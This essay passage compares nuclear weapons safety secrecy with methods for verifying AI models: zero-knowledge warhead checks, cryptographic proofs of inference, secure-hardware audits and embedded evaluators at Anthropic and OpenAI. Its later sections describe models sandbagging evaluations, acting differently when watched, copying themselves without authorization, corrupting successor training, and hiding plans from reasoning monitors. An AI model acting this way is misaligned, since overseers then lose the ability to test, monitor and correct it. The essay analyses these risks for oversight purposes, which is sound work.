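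The Spokesman-Review reported that October that the Board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless new members arrived. Before leaving, Summers delegated the authority to require reports from the department to senior officials, and the Board said its technical staff would continue to oversee the sites. In December 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) described the Board as working at limited capacity and still evaluating safety at the Los Alamos plutonium facility. But a Board that cannot issue formal recommendations cannot compel the department to answer its concerns in public, and a resulting drop in recommendations would not be evidence that the sites had become safer.

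### The British regulator's annual reports

For about ten years, the British Ministry of Defence released annual reports by its internal watchdog, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, under freedom of information law. *'Devastating' nuclear accident risks kept under wraps*, an article by the Scottish investigative news site The Ferret, counts 86 mentions of "regulatory risks" in the reports for 2005 to 2015, 13 of them high priority. The last of these reports called the shortage of skilled staff "the principal threat to the delivery of nuclear safety". The ministry stopped publishing the reports in 2017.

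Peter Burt, a researcher, asked the Ministry of Defence for the 2015–16 report. In December 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, in *Ministry of Defence* (2018), rejected the ministry's argument that disclosure would harm the conduct of public affairs, but accepted that the national security exemption applied. Both sides appealed. The First-tier Tribunal ruled for the ministry in *Ministry of Defence; Peter Burt v Information Commissioner* (2021), 19 months after the hearing.

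Judge Chris Hughes compared the regulator to one that inspects cars. He reasoned that the public needs to know the cars are safe, but the regulator also owes the manufacturer some confidentiality. He pointed out that newer reports would discuss the planned Dreadnought submarines, that Russia had become more aggressive, and that foreign states could combine small pieces of information. He accepted that the tribunal had heard no evidence that a hostile state had used the reports already published. The tribunal heard important parts of the case in private, so Burt could not respond to them.

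The point about the new submarines is a good reason to redact passages about their design. The car comparison is weaker, because a car regulator that keeps a blueprint confidential still tells drivers when the brakes are faulty. Partial release was clearly possible, because the ministry disclosed an extract from the disputed report before the hearing. The extract showed that the regulator had too few staff to complete all its "essential tasks".

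Since then, outsiders have had to look for hints. The Ferret's *Revealed* found a graphic in another ministry report with a downward arrow beside the regulator's symbol, suggesting that its rating had worsened in 2019–20. The report's text did not mention the arrow and concluded that there was "substantial" assurance that the regulator was effective. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator still publishes some routine information. Its *Vulcan Naval Reactor Test Establishment DNSR Quarterly Report* (2026) covers April to June 2026, but only at one reactor test site.

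### What the Coulport files contained

Britain stores the warheads for its Trident missiles at Coulport, on Loch Long in Scotland, near the submarine base at Faslane. In 2019 the news site The Ferret asked the Scottish Environment Protection Agency for its files on radioactive problems at the two sites. Sceptical Scot, a commentary site, says the agency quietly dropped the request, along with nearly 1,000 others, after a cyber-attack. The Ferret asked again in 2023 and 2024. After consulting the Ministry of Defence, the agency withheld most of the files on national security grounds.

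The Scottish Information Commissioner, David Hamilton, could read the withheld papers himself and judged them passage by passage. In June 2025 he ruled in *Decision Notice 147/2025* that most of the material was "generally non-specific and procedural", and that releasing it threatened nothing "other than reputations". Much of it concerned poor maintenance. He let the agency withhold building names, specific locations and the timing of repairs, which he thought could help an attacker.

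On the day the files were due, the ministry told him it had not had time to review everything. The Ferret's *Navy made legal threats to try and keep nuclear pollution secret* reports that naval officials warned of legal action and commanders lobbied him in a late-evening online meeting. He did not give way, and the agency released 33 files on 5 August.

The Ferret's *Loch polluted by radioactive waste from nuclear bomb plant* reports that a worn-out pipe coupling failed in August 2019 in a building where staff had handled tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads, for more than 30 years. Up to 15 cubic meters of water escaped and probably drained into the loch. Nobody took a sample until the next day, when most of the water had gone, and it took ten days to discover that the water was radioactive. The navy promised 23 improvements, but two more pipes burst in 2021, and inspectors found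 in 2022 that many of the improvements were late. A navy review had found that about half the components it examined were past their design life.

The files also showed that the agency had found the tritium levels "very low", and the agency told The Ferret that the risk from the sites' discharges was "of no regulatory concern". The maintenance failures deserved criticism, particularly at a nuclear weapons depot, but the leak itself seems to have been minor, although six years of refusals had encouraged people to imagine something worse.

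### One navy under two information laws

The Ferret was less successful when it asked the ministry directly. The table lists the main British cases.

| Information requested | Who held it | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety regulator's 2015–16 report | Ministry of Defence | UK tribunal, 2021 | Withheld, except for an extract |
| Files on radioactivity at Faslane and Coulport | Scottish environment agency | Scottish commissioner, 2025 | Mostly released |
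| What happened in six incidents at Faslane | Ministry of Defence | UK commissioner, 2026 | Withheld |
| Length of Trident submarine patrols | Ministry of Defence | UK commissioner, 2026 | Withheld |
| Number of Trident submariners leaving the navy | Ministry of Defence | UK commissioner, 2026 | Withheld |

Scottish law applied to the Coulport files because a Scottish agency held them. That law requires officials to show that disclosure would cause substantial harm, which Hamilton says is a stricter test than the British one. The commissioners may also have judged the evidence differently. The cases were not identical, since a description of a recent submarine incident could be more useful to an enemy than a six-year-old report of a burst pipe. Still, outsiders evidently learn more when a second body, under a different law, holds a copy of the record. The Danes had benefited similarly from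 American releases about Thule.

The six Faslane incidents happened in 2023 and early 2024, and under the ministry's definitions each had "actual or potential for radioactive release to the environment". The Ferret asked about them in April 2024. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, in *Secretary of State for Defence (Ministry of Defence)* (2026), upheld the ministry's refusal to release the information but found that it had broken the law by answering late. According to The Ferret's *Trident problems hidden in ‘more volatile world’*, the commissioner cited worsening international security, though the ministry had given outline accounts of some of the more serious incidents at Faslane as recently as 2018. The public cannot tell whether the six incidents were any more harmful than the Coulport flood.

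## Proving a fact about a secret object without revealing it

The British disputes were about how much of a document the public could see. Arms control inspectors have a harder problem, because they may need to check a nuclear warhead without learning anything about its design. Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues write in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* that this problem has challenged arms control for more than five decades. Physicists now have partial solutions, and AI developers have begun to use related methods to prove facts about models they keep secret.

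### Measurements behind a barrier

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors can count by looking at missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement would need a way to tell real ones from fakes. Otherwise a country could dismantle the fakes and keep the warheads. A detailed radiograph would help inspectors tell them apart but would also show the other side how the weapon works.

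The usual method is an information barrier, in which an instrument measures the warhead's radiation, a computer analyzes the data without displaying them, and a green or red light shows the result. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains why neither side can easily trust such a box. The host country has to make sure that the box doesn't leak secrets. The inspector has to make sure that the light reflects a genuine measurement, even though the host has probably had the box beforehand and a green light looks the same whether or not somebody has tampered with the box. Complex electronics give both sides more places to hide something.

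The two sides also have to agree on what the box tests. It can test attributes, such as whether an object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system that would have confirmed only that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium exceeded a minimum mass, and that its isotopes were within set limits. But a host that knows the minimum mass also knows how much plutonium it can remove without failing the test. Alternatively, the box can compare the object with a template, a detailed measurement of a warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. This test is harder to fool, but the box must also keep the template secret.

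### A proof with marbles

Glaser and his colleagues wanted to avoid taking the secret measurement at all. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which is a way to convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They explain it with marbles.

Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, and in each pair she puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they match, the bags almost certainly matched too. Bob still can't tell how many marbles came from the bags, because he never saw how many were already in those two buckets.

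If the bags differ, Alice can hide the difference only by making one pair of buckets unequal. Bob leaves that pair uncounted one time in ten, so he catches her 90 percent of the time. A second round raises this to 99 percent.

### The same proof with neutrons

The design that the three published in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) uses neutrons instead of marbles:

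1. The two sides agree on a total count, N_max, that every detector should show at the end.
2. With the inspector absent, the host works out how many neutrons each detector would count through a reference warhead. The host then exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up the difference from N_max. This preload is the complement of the reference image, much like a photographic negative.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under inspection.
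4. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds to the counts.
5. Both sides read the detectors. If the object matches the reference, every detector shows about N_max, as if the beam had passed through nothing.

Suppose N_max is 1,000. A detector behind a thick part of the reference warhead would count 400 neutrons, so the host preloads it with 600. Another behind a thin part would count 700, so the host preloads it with 300. If the inspected warhead is genuine, both detectors reach a total of about 1,000. Neutrons arrive at random, and such counts typically vary by about the square root of their size, here 32, so the inspector sees readings mostly between 940 and 1,060. She could have produced the same readings with an empty beam and no preloads, so she learns nothing about the design from them.

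Suppose the host has removed some material, and 550 neutrons get through the thick part instead of 400. That detector shows about 1,150, which exceeds N_max by nearly five times the usual scatter. A genuine warhead would give a reading that far off less than once in 100,000 tries. A subtler change that let through only 30 extra neutrons would be indistinguishable from noise in a single exposure. Over 25 exposures, however, the excess adds up to 750 while the scatter grows only to about 158, so inspectors can detect smaller differences if they have enough time.

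The preload has to vary randomly too. If the host could set it to exactly 600, only the last 400 neutrons would add any randomness, and the readings would vary by about 20 instead of 32. An inspector with enough readings could calculate the secret 400 from that variation. The host prevents this by making the preload with neutrons, so its count also varies randomly.

A host with a fake warhead can prepare a preload that matches the fake, so the inspector chooses which preload goes with which warhead in step 3. With one reference and one fake, she pairs each with its own preload half the time, and in those cases the fake passes. If the host has to prepare new preloads for each round, the fake has a one in 32 chance of passing five rounds, so the chance of catching the host is about 97 percent, although Glaser (2015) gives 95 percent.

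An inspector is more likely to catch a cheating host when there are more objects. Suppose a host presents one reference warhead and nine fakes, with a matching preload for each. The reference gets its own preload one time in ten, and otherwise there is a mismatch. If the test misses 10 percent of mismatches, the host escapes detection with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Three independent rounds reduce this to less than 1 percent.

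### Tests with metal cubes and plutonium filters

That figure of 0.19 comes from Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, who built a small version of the system at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in place, so the tube stores its count without electronics that the host could hack or the inspector could bug.

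The experimenters used patterns of two-inch steel and aluminum cubes under an aluminum hood in place of warheads, and put a row of seven detectors behind them. They added up ten exposures for each pattern, for an N_max of 1,191 bubbles, and calculated how often a matching object would by chance give readings at least as uneven as those they measured.

| Object under the hood | Probability of such uneven readings from a matching object |
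|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 0.47 |
| Pattern swapped left to right | Less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminum | 0.013 |

The system easily caught the first three changes. Its detection of the last is doubtful, because a matching object would look that uneven about once in 77 inspections. An inspector who rejected every object that uneven would wrongly accuse an honest host several times while checking a few hundred warheads. Philippe and his colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests. They used only one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show how well the system would work on a warhead.

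A radiograph at one energy may also miss a fake with the right shape but the wrong isotopes. Other physicists have therefore used resonances, the energies at which each isotope interacts strongly with radiation. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes one such test. In *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2018) simulated a version that uses neutrons. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment showing that this version can work.

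In the neutron version, the host puts a filter of undisclosed composition in the beam with the object, and the inspector learns at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and filter. This still gives her an upper limit on what is in the warhead, but a filter with one or two kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium would make that limit too high to be useful.

### Objections from Sandia

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia panel of Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the 2014 design. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice because it gives her some influence over a measurement that the host otherwise controls. Their main objection was that the method shows only that objects are alike. Even if every object a host presented were identical, they wrote, all of them could be equivalent to "an empty container". An inspector therefore needs a reference warhead that she already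 trusts, and somebody has to guard it between inspections. Taking one from a deployed missile would help, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes, but it would not prove that the warhead is real.

The panel also worried about failed tests. Any reading that is not flat exposes part of the preload, and with it part of the design. If the warhead sits slightly out of place, its internal edges show up as lines. If the neutron source never switches on, the inspector sees the whole preload. Smaller errors could leak the design gradually over many inspections, even if every warhead passes. Philippe and his colleagues see a benefit in the risk of exposure, because it may deter a host from cheating. But an honest host with a badly aligned detector would also reveal design information.

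The panel suggested tipping all the detectors into a box before anyone counts them, so the inspector would learn that one detector's count was off but not where that detector had been. Repetition takes a computer almost no time, but each measurement here could take minutes to hours. The panel doubted that inspectors could make many more than a few dozen measurements on each object.

In cryptography, a zero-knowledge exchange is supposed to convince only the person who takes part, because anybody else must allow for the possibility that the two sides made it up. Governments would want it to convince outsiders too, since they would need to show other countries that they had not colluded. Of the method's difficulties, this one matters most to the public, because citizens would still have to take the inspector's word.

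### From matching warheads to safety claims

If inspectors had compared the two Goldsboro bombs with other unmodified Mark 39s, a match would have shown that the bombs were normal for their type, but the safety problem was in the type itself. A match can support a safety claim only after someone has shown that the reference weapon is safe. Showing that requires predicting how the weapon's many parts would behave in a fire or crash, not just measuring one property with an instrument.

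Matching could still answer a narrower question, such as whether a weapon has received a required modification. Comparing the Goldsboro bombs with a modified bomb might have revealed that they lacked the improved switch, if the measurement could detect a part that small. An attribute test might confirm that a warhead has some of the safety features Kidder graded without revealing the rest of its design.

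### Fixing a document before a dispute

The simplest computing method protects documents with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter changes the string completely, and with a sound function, finding two files that give the same string is practically impossible. An organization can publish the string now and the file years later, and anyone can then confirm that the file hasn't changed. If the contents are easy to guess, the organization should add random characters before hashing so that outsiders can't test their guesses against the string. If it expects to redact the file, it can hash each page separately so that readers can check the pages it releases.

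Hashes could also support arms control. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) cites an earlier proposal for a "cryptographic escrow" for treaty declarations. A country could commit to a full list of its warheads, then reveal the entries one at a time as trust grew.

Suppose the American military had published a hash of every entry in its secret accident record. People in the 1960s would have known there were about 1,000 entries, and readers today could check that nobody had rewritten them. They still would not know whether the entries were accurate or what crews had failed to report. An AI developer could similarly publish a hash of a safety report before releasing a model, so that it could not quietly improve the report after an incident. But it could also publish hashes of two contradictory reports and later reveal the more flattering one, unless somebody required it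 to say what each hash was for.

### Proofs about a hidden model

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that many developers keep secret. A customer who sends such a model a question cannot tell which model answered. A cryptographic proof of inference can show that the answer came from a particular set of weights.

The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights much as a hash fixes a document. It then runs the model and produces a proof that every step of the calculation was correct. The proof can be much shorter than the calculation because it replaces an enormous number of checks with a few at random points. Similarly, two different straight lines cross at most once, so two lines that agree at a random point are almost certainly the same. The software gets its random points from a hash of what the developer has already committed,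 so no inspector has to be present. Anybody can check the proof later, which avoids the Sandia panel's problem with third parties.

These proofs have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights. In November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced FlashProve, which it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active at a time.

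Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on one high-end graphics processor. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. At 110 tokens per second, a developer could prove the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions of about 1,000 tokens each in roughly 80 minutes. The checker would need the questions and could then work out the score.

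The proof covers a slightly different model from the original. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware, so these systems prove facts about a copy that uses only whole numbers. Solberg (2026), whose paper *Sable* describes a competing system, notes that FlashProve's copy disagrees with the original about the most likely next token at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. For Sable's own copy of the model Qwen2.5-32B, the figure is nearly 14 percent. Such differences may have little effect on test scores. Sable's copies of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But a safety score proved for the copy doesn't automatically apply to the original.

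Solberg also points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. That is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for a long reply that might contain dangerous instructions. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. Sable proves whole replies, but its proofs leak information about the weights. About 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

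Software errors are another risk. Anthropic's collaborators verified FlashProve's protocol with a proof-checking program, but Pogorelec reports that the company does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. Proofs about how a developer trained a model have so far covered smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for up to 13 billion weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a workshop held by the research group FAR.AI, describes considerable interest in a more immediate use, which is proving that a running model is the same version that outsiders evaluated.

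### Hardware that signs for what it ran

Secure hardware usually needs less computation than a cryptographic proof. The processor encrypts a protected region of memory so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. It also hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. In this procedure, called remote attestation, a checker compares the signed hash with the hash of the software both sides agreed to run.

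*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used a protected region of a chip to run safety and ability tests on an AI model with eight billion weights. The developer and the auditor each send their encrypted secrets to the protected region. The chip then signs a statement linking hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the score, and the statement goes into a public log. Later, a user can get a signed confirmation that a reply came from the model with that score.

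The prototype was expensive because it ran on general-purpose processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report a 21.7-fold cost increase, but that figure covers only the change of processor, and the protection roughly doubles the cost. They expect protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times.

| System | Method | Largest model tested | Cost or time compared with ordinary use | Keeps weights secret |
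|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Cryptographic proof | 400 billion weights | 72 to 94 times | Yes |
| Sable | Cryptographic proof | 32 billion weights | 41 to 50 times | No |
| Attestable Audits | Secure hardware | 8 billion weights | About 48 times | Yes |

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of a commercial model in which neither side could see the other's secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that normally either the evaluators have to send their questions to the developer, which could then train a model on them, or the developer has to hand over its weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on protected graphics processors. A 2024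 trial with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute had used only public material and the old model GPT-2.

The pilot ran on Google's cloud, so the company whose model was under test also had physical control of the machines. Nobody has suggested that Google interfered, but chip makers do not promise protection against every attack by whoever controls the hardware. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes an Nvidia document that excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the protections of its H100 processor. Remote connections have weaknesses too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tried seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting a user's data to a compromised machine after the user had verified a genuine one.

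Most customers cannot use even this imperfect check. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the main AI services of Amazon and Google do not offer attested replies through their ordinary interfaces.

### Whether the test was the right one

A valid proof of a test score does not show that the test covers the harm people are worried about. Schnabl and colleagues scored their model on exam questions, summaries and its responses to toxic prompts. None of these would show whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. They also cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Such a model's score would be misleading even if the proof were valid.

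A proof that a warhead passed its tests does not cover dangers that weapon engineers had not thought to test for. Before Sandia's experiments with charred circuit boards, a warhead could have passed every electrical test in its specification, and even a perfect proof of those results would not have revealed the danger the experiments found.

Developers can also choose which results to prove. A signed score shows that one run took place, but the developer may have tried ten versions of the test and published the best result. A public log prevents this only if developers must record every run in it.

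Double-blind testing keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also prevents the public from judging whether the questions were any good. In the Google pilot, the public would have to rely on the judgment of AVERI, the Singapore institute and the people who wrote the questions.

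## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

A proof of a test score is only as useful as the test, and outsiders can't easily judge a developer's tests without seeing how it trained and used the model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators continuing access inside their companies on agreed terms. Like the Drell panel, these embedded assessors read secret evidence and report to people who cannot read it. But they work by permission of the company they are reviewing, whereas the Drell panel worked for a committee of Congress.

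### What AI developers keep confidential

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has seen much of what developers normally withhold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided in the autumn of 2026 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes measurements from training runs, the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models, estimates of how much AI speeds up the company's research, and forecasts for a future model. For an earlier review, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had cut from a public risk report, along with a draft of its own internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

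Most of this secrecy comes from fear of competitors. If a rival knew how a leading developer divided its computing power among different kinds of training, it could copy that division without paying for the experiments used to find it.

Some of the secrecy also protects security. AI developers use software to monitor their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. METR's *Updates* page describes two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking such software, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Publishing the details before the companies had fixed the vulnerabilities would have been a mistake, for the same reason that the Navy was right not to publicize the flaw in its Polaris missile.

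Secrets shared with outside reviewers can leak from the reviewers too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, they tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

### Where the nuclear comparison is weak, and where it holds

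Anyone with an internet connection can test a released AI model. A graduate student can ask it for help with a crime ten thousand times and publish the answers, whereas private citizens were never able to test how a Mark 39 nuclear bomb responds to heat. AI companies' secrets are also mainly commercial. Weapon designs are secret by law, but a company usually keeps a training method secret only by choice and can later decide to disclose it.

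There is no agreed physical principle that makes an AI model safe. Sandia's engineers could show a weak link to a skeptic with the right clearance and let them heat it, but an assessor who can read everything an AI developer owns has no such part to look for. Unlike a weak link, a model also sometimes behaves differently because someone is testing it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes the group's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of being tested or watched affects their behavior.

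The comparison is much stronger for models the public cannot use. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before its release. For example, the model might set up unauthorized copies of itself on the company's computers or corrupt the training of its successor. Outsiders cannot test for this, just as Goldsboro's residents could not inspect a ready/safe switch.

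Testing only the public models can give the wrong answer. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the old rate. After METR added scores from internal models, that reading was no longer plausible. The public evidence was genuine and anyone could check it, but it left out the newest and most capable systems.

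### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times before it began working inside the company. In October 2025 it assessed a pilot report on the risk that Claude models would sabotage the company's work, relying partly on unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026 it reviewed an unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

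In the next review, published in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey showed very little, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

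On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-level access, as Abdullahi (2026) described it in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, they could use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company gave them hardware and a place to work. Anthropic likened them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It promised not to veto their risk analyses, though it could require narrow redactions.

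METR published the result three weeks later as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work had started well before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ran from 12 August to 29 October, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. That is roughly half a year of one person's work, plus about 15 interviews, to assess a very complicated research organization.

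METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If both central estimates are right, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

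The main published evidence is an index that combines many test results into one score. METR analyzed the index and estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could not narrow the range of 1.1 to 2.9 by much.

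METR's judgment drew on much more than this, but readers cannot see most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. For instance, Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This may be the most important finding in the report, since it bears on whether the acceleration will continue, and readers have to take it on trust.

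The redactions had a broad effect, though Anthropic told METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason if rapid AI progress is dangerous, because a report warning about the danger should not help other companies go faster. But the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how many it would have made without that interest.

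METR could say all this because it had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It admitted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, and cautioned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it. Readers of the full METR report might therefore still disagree about the evidence, whereas the Goldsboro files settled what had happened to the switch once people could read them.

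Anthropic broadly accepts METR's conclusion, but this is weaker confirmation than a similar admission from a bomber command would have been. Air Force officials had nothing to gain from a finding that their bombs were dangerous, while a company that sells AI models may gain from a finding that its models are improving at twice the usual speed.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it seemed plausible the true figure exceeded 2.

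METR used unpublished numbers to calculate the speed-up implied by one of Anthropic's main indicators, and got 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". The public wording was accurate in the same way as the Pentagon's 1981 summary of Goldsboro. Anthropic's best estimate was below 2, and it had some reason to think even that was too high. But readers of the public version would have assumed a comfortable margin that Anthropic's own staff did not think existed.

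In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But they disagreed about whether those models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set itself as an early warning. METR thought it plausible that they had. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further, saying that from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, it looked as if the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

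METR's correction of the August report is the best evidence so far that embedded review can be useful. No outsider could have found the gap between the two versions of the report by testing Claude. Anthropic also deserves some credit for letting METR publish its disagreement, since it had the right to redact this review too. But the correction reached the public in November and concerned models from July, so a review of an AI company can be out of date when it appears. This was less of a problem for nuclear weapons, which stayed in service for decades, so a review that took two years still covered the weapons on the aircraft.

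### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same kind of employee-level access. The program OpenAI announced on 16 November is considerably more restrictive, as NPR also observed in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The table lists the four assessors and their scopes, which are taken from quotations in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and from Transluce's announcement.

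| Assessor | What it is examining | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, and OpenAI's researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own software for analyzing models' internal workings |
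| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts from earlier runs |

(A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.)

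Apollo's assignment comes closest to the kind of physical argument that Sandia developed for its weapons. A team of six has four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their overseers, that tough tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. The last claim matters most because, if monitors could not have seen subversion, failing to find any in tests or internal use is weak evidence that none took place. A model that had learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning could pass the tests, evade the monitors and make the training records look clean, so an assessor can't treat the four claims as independent safeguards and multiply their probabilities of failure.

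Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. A stricter rule applies to conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps unverified claims out of the findings, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish some of its best leads. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest to something, which should discourage OpenAI from refusing.

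Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has been the most explicit about its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They can see the raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, and can ask for more material as they go. OpenAI decides whether to provide it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

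Transluce will also see at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but its agreement forbids it to publish any results about such models, which are the ones outsiders most need help with. The public will learn more about released models, which it can already test to some extent. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes over access and redactions there. The committee could therefore act on findings the public never hears about. It is hard to know in advance whether it would, and the SRAM-A stayed on alert through years of private warnings.

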